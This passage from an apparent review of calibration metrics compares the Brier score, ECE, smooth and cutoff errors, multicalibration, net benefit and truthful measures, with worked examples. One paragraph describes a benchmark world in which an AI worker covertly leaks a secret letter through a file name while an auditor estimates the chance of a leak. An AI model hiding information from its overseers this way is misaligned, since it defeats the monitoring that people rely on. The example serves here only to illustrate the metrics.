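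The choice of distributions had a large effect on RMSE but almost none on the root Brier score, which Yousef and colleagues found very counter-intuitive. The floor, which is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), explains most of this difference. If the floor is 0.18 and the RMSE rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the root Brier score rises only from 0.425 to 0.427. The floor also varies little between distributions with the same AUC. Chen and colleagues' values, for example, were 0.1814 and 0.1783.

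They were also puzzled that the six pairs combining a normal distribution with a different one had the largest RMSE, although the pair of two normal distributions had one of the smallest. This may be because the true probability does not rise steadily with the score when one class has more extreme scores than the other in both directions. Logistic regression on the plain score and isotonic regression can't fit such a curve.

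The ranking of calibrators also changed for very strong classifiers. On real spam and malware data with AUCs above 0.99, ordinary logistic regression did much worse than in the simulations. Yousef and colleagues reproduced this by simulating scores concentrated at the two ends of the scale, but only when they raised the AUC to 0.99. Results from classifiers of ordinary strength may therefore not apply to nearly perfect ones.

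### Why RMSE and the Brier score disagreed about a second score

The two measures differed most when Yousef and colleagues gave logistic regression the scores of two classifiers instead of one. They ran 23,040 configurations and counted how often the combined calibrator beat both single-score calibrators. By root Brier score, it beat both in at least 80 percent of configurations with small training sets and in almost all configurations with more than 40 cases per class. By RMSE, it beat both in less than about 7 percent of configurations, and that share barely changed as the training sets grew.

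Their formulas suggest that this happens because RMSE uses a different target for each calibrator, whereas the Brier score compares both with the same outcomes. RMSE compares a single-score calibrator with the probability of the event given that score, and a two-score calibrator with the probability given both. The probability given both scores separates the cases better but is harder to learn, because the calibrator has another coefficient to estimate and the true relationship may be more complicated.

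This explanation can be tested on a case simple enough to calculate. Take the bell curves of Chen and colleagues and add a second score that is equally informative and independent of the first within each class. Together the two scores have an AUC of about 0.88. Suppose the RMSE of the fitted calibrator rises from 0.04 with one score to 0.05 with two:

| Measure | One score | Two scores |
|---|---|---|
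| Average of *q*(1 − *q*), using each calibrator's own target | 0.181 | 0.138 |
| RMSE to its own target | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.140 |
| Root Brier score | 0.428 | 0.374 |
| RMSE to the probability given both scores | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The second score adds 0.0009 to the squared distance from the target but lowers the floor by about 0.043, so RMSE gets worse while the Brier score gets much better, as in the experiments. The last row shows the results when both calibrators are measured against the same target. RMSE and the Brier score then agree, as they must when both calibrators share one *q*.

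Yousef and colleagues also use a real dataset as a check. It contains network traffic from an attack on a video surveillance system, with threat scores from two detection programs. Kitsune separated malicious from harmless packets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99999, while Suricata's AUC was 0.500002, no better than guessing. A useless second score should leave the target unchanged, and the results for the two scores together were identical to those for Kitsune alone.

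A low RMSE to a calibrator's own target can be very misleading, as Suricata's results show. Every calibrator gave every packet a probability of about 0.5, which is correct given Suricata's scores. The RMSE was therefore about 0 even with ten training cases per class, but the root Brier score was 0.5 and the predictions were useless for finding the attack.

*ProbabilityBench* makes the opposite change by hiding information. In one of its worlds, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by writing it at a certain position in a file name. If the auditor knows the secret letter and finds it at that position, the probability of a leak is 26/27, or 0.963. If the auditor knows only that the secret is one of four letters, the probability for the same file name is 0.867, and if the secret is one of eight letters, it is 0.765. Perfect predictions have an RMSE to *q* of 0 at all three levels of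 information, but the benchmark's formulas imply that their Brier scores are 0.019, 0.064 and 0.111.

Two predictors can be compared by their RMSE to the true probability *q* only if *q* is conditional on the same information for both. The Brier score on the same cases is the safer measure for comparing predictors that use different sets of features.

### Trees that are calibrated but far from the truth

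The target was the same for every model in Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*. They simulated outcomes from known probabilities and fitted decision trees of different sizes. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same probability. The table shows averages over 100 simulated datasets for trees chosen by different criteria:

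| Tree | Leaves | Squared distance to *q* | Brier score | ICI | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.012 | 1.807 |
| Lowest ICI | 10 | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.012 | 1.262 |
| Lowest Brier score | 31 | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.014 | 0.284 |
| Lowest KL divergence | 97 | 0.008 | 0.207 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Largest | 1,999 | 0.134 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 4.190 |

The KL divergence here measures whether the predictions are distributed like the true probabilities, by comparing a histogram of each.

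The five-leaf tree is very well calibrated, with an ICI of 0.012, but the root-mean-square distance between its predictions and the true probabilities is about 0.11. It predicts only five distinct values, while the true risks vary continuously. The tree with the lowest ICI has ten leaves and a distance of about 0.09.

Shaker and Hüllermeier use a small example to show why tree size matters so much. They sum squared errors over both classes, which doubles every term. A tree with a single leaf has no calibration error and a grouping loss of 0.15. One split changes these to 0.005 and 0.025. Splitting until every leaf contains only one class raises the calibration error to 0.29, because each prediction rests on very few cases. The grouping loss rises again, to 0.12, because the tree can predict only 0 or 1 and so gives many different cases the same prediction.

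Fernandes Machado and colleagues conclude that it is better to choose models by the KL divergence between the two histograms. In their table, however, the tree chosen this way has the most realistic spread of predictions but twice the squared distance to *q* of the tree chosen by Brier score. Histograms do not record which case got which prediction, so in the invented population the predictor with reversed labels has exactly the right histogram even though every prediction is wrong by 0.6.

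The Brier score did better than either alternative. The tree closest to the true probabilities had 30 leaves and a squared distance of 0.003. Choosing by the Brier score, which uses outcomes instead of true probabilities, gave a tree with 31 leaves and a squared distance of 0.004. In every row of the table, the Brier score exceeds the squared distance by 0.20, to within rounding. This difference is the floor, which is the same for all the trees and so does not affect their ranking.

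The spread of predictions is still a useful warning sign. For a calibrated model, the variance of the predictions equals the variance of the true probabilities minus the grouping loss, so the predictions vary less than the true probabilities when the model gives the same prediction to cases whose true probabilities differ. Fernandes Machado and colleagues divided the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the predictions by the same distance for the true probabilities. For random forests, this ratio was 0.81 when the data included 50 irrelevant variables and 0.61 with 100. For XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, it was 1.02 in both cases. With real data the true spread is unknown, so the researchers had to use an assumed distribution, and the reliability of the check depends on that assumption.

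### When the true probabilities get a worse calibration score

Noise is a second reason ECE can favour predictors that lump cases together. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's experiment on the amount of calibration data, the methods whose predictions were concentrated in the fewest bins tended to get the best ECE. Each of those bins held many cases, so chance added little to its calibration gap.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which this effect reverses the ranking of a perfect predictor and an uninformative one. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The perfect predictor reports them exactly and so gives every case a different prediction. Without bins, each case forms its own group, and the average gap is about 0.48. The uninformative predictor gives every case 0.5, which puts them all in one group, and with 1,000 cases the average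 gap is about 0.013. The Brier score ranks the two correctly in expectation, at 0.241 for the true probabilities and 0.250 for the constant, but the difference is too small for 1,000 cases to always show it.

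## Errors that both families miss, and measures designed to catch them

ECE, RMS calibration error and the Brier score can all mislead in ways that better binning does not fix. Researchers have proposed other measures for cases where tiny changes in the predictions cause large jumps in the measured error, errors cancel between groups of people, some wrong decisions are worse than others, or forecasters gain by misreporting.

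### Large jumps from tiny changes

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, describe a population in which the event always happens in one half of cases and never happens in the other. A predictor that gives every case 0.5 is calibrated. Suppose its predictions then move by 0.001 in the right direction, down in the half without events and up in the half with them:

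| Predictions | ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.249 |

The second set of predictions is slightly better, but its calibration errors are almost 0.5 because the two halves no longer share a prediction. The Brier score barely changes because refinement falls from 0.25 to 0 while the squared calibration error rises from 0 to 0.249.

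The binned ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. With 15 bins of equal width, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. With 10 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.499.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated:

distance from calibration = the smallest average of |*f* − *g*| over all perfectly calibrated predictors *g*

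In the example, moving every prediction back to 0.5 takes a change of 0.001, so the distance is 0.001.

This definition is easy to understand, but the distance can depend on the features as well as on the predictions and outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 0.4 for half the cases and 0.6 for the other half, and the event happens in 50 percent of each half. If the features provide no further information, the only calibrated predictor gives every case 0.5, and the distance is 0.1.

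But suppose the features also identify a sixth of the 0.6 cases as certain non-events and a sixth of the 0.4 cases as certain events. Among the remaining cases, the event happens exactly as often as predicted. Changing the predictions for only the identified cases to 0.5 makes all the predictions calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.017. An analyst who has only the predictions and outcomes cannot tell the two situations apart.

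Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based on predictions and outcomes alone can avoid this problem. The same data can come from a population with a distance of order *α* and from one with a distance of order *α*². They therefore look for measures that stay within this unavoidable range, and one of these is the smooth calibration error:

smooth calibration error = the largest possible average of *w*(*f*)(*y* − *f*)

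Here *w* is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the prediction and has a slope of at most 1. Without the slope limit, the best choice would be +1 wherever predictions are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, which gives ECE. With the limit, nearby predictions must have similar weights. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth error in the example is about 0.0005.

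The drawback of the smooth error is that it is harder to interpret. In the invented population, the shifted and stretched predictors are both wrong by 0.1 everywhere, but their smooth errors are 0.10 and 0.04. The weight can be −1 throughout for the shifted predictor, but for the stretched predictor it must change sign between 0.1 and 0.9, where the slope limit allows a total change of only 0.8.

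The smooth error also says little about the exact distance. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give the relationship as

distance² / 8 ≤ smooth calibration error ≤ 2 × distance

A smooth error of 0.02 is therefore compatible with any distance from 0.01 to 0.4.

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) describes a connection between the smooth error and the Brier score. If an analyst may recalibrate only by adding a correction with a slope of at most 1, the largest possible fall in the Brier score lies between the square of the smooth error and twice the smooth error. In the example, such a correction can lower the score by only about 0.001, while an unrestricted correction could lower it by 0.249.

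Błasiok and colleagues suggest that analysts who want to keep using bins add the bin width to the binned ECE. With unlimited data, this sum is an upper bound on the distance. For ten bins of equal width and a binned ECE of 0.03, the distance is then at most 0.13. They also recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount, so that the result does not depend on where one boundary falls.

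### Opposite errors in two groups

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 0.3, but the true risk is 0.2 for the 500 women and 0.4 for the 500 men. This is a case of grouping loss. The model is calibrated overall, so ECE, RMS calibration error and the distance from calibration are all 0. The Brier score is 0.21, the same as if every patient's true risk were 0.3.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a notion of group fairness, requires predictions to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, as women and people over 65 do. Multicalibration is the same as ordinary calibration if the only group is the whole population, and the same as strong calibration if every combination of features is a group.

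In practice some tolerance *α* is necessary. One version multiplies the gap for each group and prediction by the share of the population it affects, and requires the result to be at most *α*. For the women in the example, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

With unlimited data, a simple procedure achieves this:

1. Find a group and a prediction for which the result exceeds *α*.
2. Move those predictions to the observed frequency.
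3. Repeat until no result exceeds *α*.

The procedure must end because each correction lowers the Brier score by more than *α*², and the score cannot fall below 0. Correcting a gap *g* that affects a share *s* of the population lowers the score by *sg*², which is more than *α*² because *s*|*g*| is above *α* and *s* is at most 1. There can therefore be at most 1/*α*² corrections, or 400 with a tolerance of 0.05. In the example, correcting the women's predictions lowers the score by 0.005, and correcting the men's lowers it by another 0.005.

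Multicalibration covers only the groups on the list, and the observed frequencies in small groups are noisy, as in the Catalan reoffending study. A less demanding option is to draw a separate reliability diagram for each important group, as Van Calster and colleagues do for ADNEX by menopausal status.

### Net benefit

In Hoessly's example, the true probability is 0.1, and a prediction of 0 has a better (lower) expected Brier score (0.1) than a prediction of 0.25 (0.1125). Whether 0 is the better prediction for a doctor depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be.

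Net benefit takes these costs into account. If someone acts on every prediction at or above a threshold *t*,

net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 5 percent means that one true positive is worth 19 false positives. At this threshold, a prediction of 0.25 leads to treatment, with an expected net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/19 = 0.053. A prediction of 0 leads to no treatment and a net benefit of 0, so 0.25 is the better prediction. At a threshold of 20 percent, a prediction of 0.25 still leads to treatment, but the expected net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9/4 = −0.125, so 0 is the better prediction.

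A prediction of 0 gets the better Brier score because the score weights all thresholds equally. Predicting 0 leads to the wrong decision for thresholds below 0.1, while predicting 0.25 does so for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25, a wider range. Someone who would never use a threshold above 0.1 has no reason to count the second range.

Van Calster and colleagues show the calculation on real patients using the ADNEX model. Doctors can use this model to choose between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour, often with a threshold of 10 percent. At that threshold, the model classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. The net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. It would have been 0.428 if every woman had received advanced surgery and 0 if none had.

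Using the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery but miss 20 malignant tumours. If each missed tumour counts as nine unnecessary operations, the difference of 0.015 is equivalent to avoiding 296 − (20 × 9) = 116 unnecessary operations.

Recalibrating ADNEX reduced its ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, but raised its net benefit at the 10 percent threshold only from 0.443 to 0.444. Much of the miscalibration therefore made little difference to decisions at that threshold.

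Net benefit ignores errors that leave a prediction on the same side of the threshold, so a model can do well at a threshold of 10 percent and badly at 40 percent. The usual remedy is a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5 and 40 percent for the ADNEX model, and across that range it had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one.

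### Calibration measures with guarantees for decisions

Calculating net benefit requires a threshold or a range of thresholds. Other researchers want a calibration measure that limits the harm to any user, whatever threshold they use. Rossellini and colleagues call such a measure actionable, and call a measure testable if analysts can estimate it reliably from a finite sample.

ECE is actionable but not testable. It limits how much a user could gain by acting on recalibrated predictions instead of the original ones, but nobody can estimate it in general without further assumptions. Distance from calibration is testable but not actionable, as one of their examples shows:

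1. The event always happens for 75 percent of cases and never happens for the rest.
2. The model gives slightly less than 0.75 to the cases with events and slightly more to those without.
3. The predictions are very close to a calibrated constant of 0.75, so the distance from calibration is almost 0.
4. A user with a threshold of 0.75 acts on every case without the event and on none of the cases with it.

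Every decision is wrong, although the same predictions would allow perfect decisions after recalibration.

Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error. For each range of predictions, they sum *y* − *f* over the cases in that range and divide by the total number of cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute value of this quantity over all ranges. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov metric is closely related but considers only ranges that start at the lowest prediction.

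The table compares these measures in the invented population, assuming the features show only which half a case is in. The nudged predictor gives 0.499 to the low half and 0.501 to the high half.

| Predictor | ECE | Distance from calibration | Smooth error | Cutoff error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Stretched | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| One-sided | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
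| Nudged | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.15 |

The cutoff error is large for the nudged predictor because a user with a threshold of 0.6 treats nobody, even though the predictions could be used to identify the half with a risk of 0.8. The constant predictor leads to the same decisions but has a cutoff error of 0, since recalibration could not improve them. An actionable measure therefore has to jump between these two predictors, and any measure that never jumps will miss that recalibration could improve the nudged predictor's decisions.

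With the loss function Rossellini and colleagues use, no recalibration that keeps the order of the predictions can reduce a user's average loss by more than twice the cutoff error. This guarantee does not cover recalibrations that change the order. Rossellini and colleagues consider the restriction sensible, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

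Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, want a guarantee without this restriction. Their starting point is swap regret, the most a user could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. They prove that no measure can do both of the following:

- limit the swap regret of every user who takes the best action for the exact prediction, with payoffs between 0 and 1
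- approach 0 as the sample grows whenever the predictor is calibrated

The proof uses the earlier example of a perfect predictor whose predictions all differ and are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In hindsight, a user could have chosen a separate action for each case to fit its outcome perfectly. For a user whose payoff is one minus the squared error, the apparent regret is at least 1/9, however large the sample.

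They get around this result by changing how people use the predictions. In their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), each prediction moves at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. The grid spacing balances the rounding error against the calibration error. If SCDL is at most *α* and users round their predictions on the corresponding grid before acting, their swap regret is at most 4*α*. An SCDL of 0.02 therefore limits the regret to 0.08 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

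Bairaktari and colleagues compare how quickly the estimation error shrinks with the number of cases *N*, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Measure | Guarantee for decisions | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | None | 1/√*N* |
| Cutoff calibration error | Only changes that keep the order of predictions | 1/√*N* |
| Binned ECE | All changes, if users round | 1/∛*N* |
| SCDL | All changes, if users round | 1/√*N* |

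With a million cases, the square-root rate gives 0.001 and the cube-root rate gives 0.01. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with the full guarantee can have a faster rate than 1/√*N*. In their experiments, SCDL still tracked swap regret when the best recalibration changed the order of the predictions, while the cutoff error did not. Chatterjee and Barber propose another measure, rankECE, which they also present as testable and actionable.

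The cutoff error should be enough for a model whose observed frequencies rise with its predictions, and it lets users act on the original predictions. SCDL is more useful when the reliability diagram has a drop too large for noise to explain.

### Lowering the measured error by misreporting

A measure is truthful if forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is truthful, but ECE on a finite sample is not. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with forecasts in blocks of three. The first event in each block depends on a fair coin, the second never happens and the third always happens.

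A truthful forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. A strategic forecaster also begins with 0.5 and then waits for the result. If the first event happened, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the second event, which cannot happen. If it did not happen, the forecaster reports 0 for the second event and 0.5 for the third, which is certain. Each block then has exactly two forecasts of 0.5 and exactly one of those events happens. Over 300 forecasts, the results are:

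| Forecaster | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster has perfect measured calibration but a Brier score twice as high. A developer can cause the same problem unintentionally by choosing the model settings that give the lowest ECE on a test set.

Researchers also want a truthful calibration measure to be complete and sound. A measure is complete if the error of a calibrated predictor approaches 0 as data accumulate, and sound if the error of a miscalibrated predictor does not. The Brier score is sound but not complete, because even predictions equal to the true probabilities usually have a positive score.

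Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster makes all the predictions before seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* achieves it, together with completeness and soundness, using the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB):

1. Choose a random boundary between 0 and 1.
2. Add up *f* − *y* for the cases below the boundary, and separately for the other cases.
3. Square both totals, add them and divide by *N*².
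4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

ATB is truthful because it does not divide by the number of cases in each bin. For each case, chance adds *q*(1 − *q*) to the expected squared total, whichever bin the case is in, so forecasters cannot reduce the noise by changing their predictions. In ordinary binned measures, the noise is smaller when more cases share a bin, which gives forecasters a reason to make their predictions more alike.

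For a calibrated predictor and randomly drawn cases, the expected ATB is the Brier score divided by *N*. With 1,000 cases and true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected ATB is 0.000241 for the true probabilities and 0.000250 for a constant prediction of 0.5. ECE without bins ranked these two predictors in the wrong order. ATB ranks them correctly on average, but the difference is so small that a single test set will often give the opposite ranking.

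*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to several classes. In its experiments, changing the number of bins could reverse the ranking of models under the usual confidence-based errors, while a truthful alternative gave more stable rankings.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, as in the coin example, truthfulness is harder to achieve. Haghtalab and colleagues compute the smooth calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts and average the results. The forecaster does not know which past errors will count, so compensating for them helps less. With this measure, a truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

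Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even if the outcomes are independent. The problem is easiest to see with measures that ignore the order of the forecasts. Suppose *n* events that each have a 50% chance of happening are followed by *n* certain events, and by a rare chance none of the first *n* happens. A forecaster who reports 0.5 throughout will appear perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of all the events happened, while one who truthfully switches to 1 for the certain events will appear badly miscalibrated.

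Such histories are extremely rare, so the advantage of misreporting can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct complete and sound measures for which a truthful forecaster's expected error is the lowest achievable error multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows. They subtract an allowance for sampling noise from an existing calibration measure, replace negative results with 0, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

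Truthfulness also conflicts with guarantees for decisions. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, consider measures that limit how much worse users do by following the forecasts than by acting on the best fixed prediction. They prove that for any complete measure of this kind, a truthful forecaster's average error stays well above 0 on some sequences where a strategic forecaster's approaches 0.

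The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain some random variation, because a forecaster can no longer rely on probabilities that are exactly at a user's threshold. Qiao and Zhao's measure uses random subsets of the forecasts and running totals of *y* − *f*. It limits the harm to users. With this variation, it is also truthful up to a factor that grows very slowly as the variation shrinks, plus a small term. For independent outcomes, it is truthful up to a constant factor even without the variation.

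### What current guidance asks evaluators to report

Van Calster and colleagues published the final version of their medical guidance as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Of the 32 measures it considers, it recommends these measures and plots as essential:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which is another name for a reliability diagram
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
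- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event

The more detailed 2024 preprint of the guidance recommends a smooth calibration curve with confidence intervals rather than a curve based on groups. It treats the Brier score and the single-number calibration measures as optional, but describes the Brier score as useful for comparing models on the same data.

The preprint advises against classification accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of events a model flags with the share of flagged cases that are events. At the 10 percent threshold, recalibrating ADNEX lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, even though it improved calibration and barely changed net benefit. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equal weight, which contradicts the choice of a 10 percent threshold.

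In machine learning, by contrast, Błasiok and colleagues call ECE the de facto standard, and benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam publish a single calibration error next to accuracy. A single number is convenient for ranking many models, and a general benchmark isn't tied to a particular decision that would determine a threshold. But an average signed gap and a reliability diagram require only the predictions and outcomes that the benchmark already has, so there is little reason to omit them.

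Medical evaluations often fall short of the guidance too. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, an article about a 2026 review by Matos, Van Calster, Celi and colleagues, reports that fairness metrics for clinical AI give little weight to clinical utility and that many lack clear definitions or clinical validation. Evaluators could partly close this gap by reporting a calibration plot and a decision curve for each group that is large enough.

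Even a model that passes all these checks can harm patients once doctors start using it, because its predictions can become what van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. If a model predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment, doctors may stop treating them. The patients then die as predicted and the model remains well calibrated, even if treatment would have saved some of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations should focus on how a model changes treatment decisions and patient outcomes.
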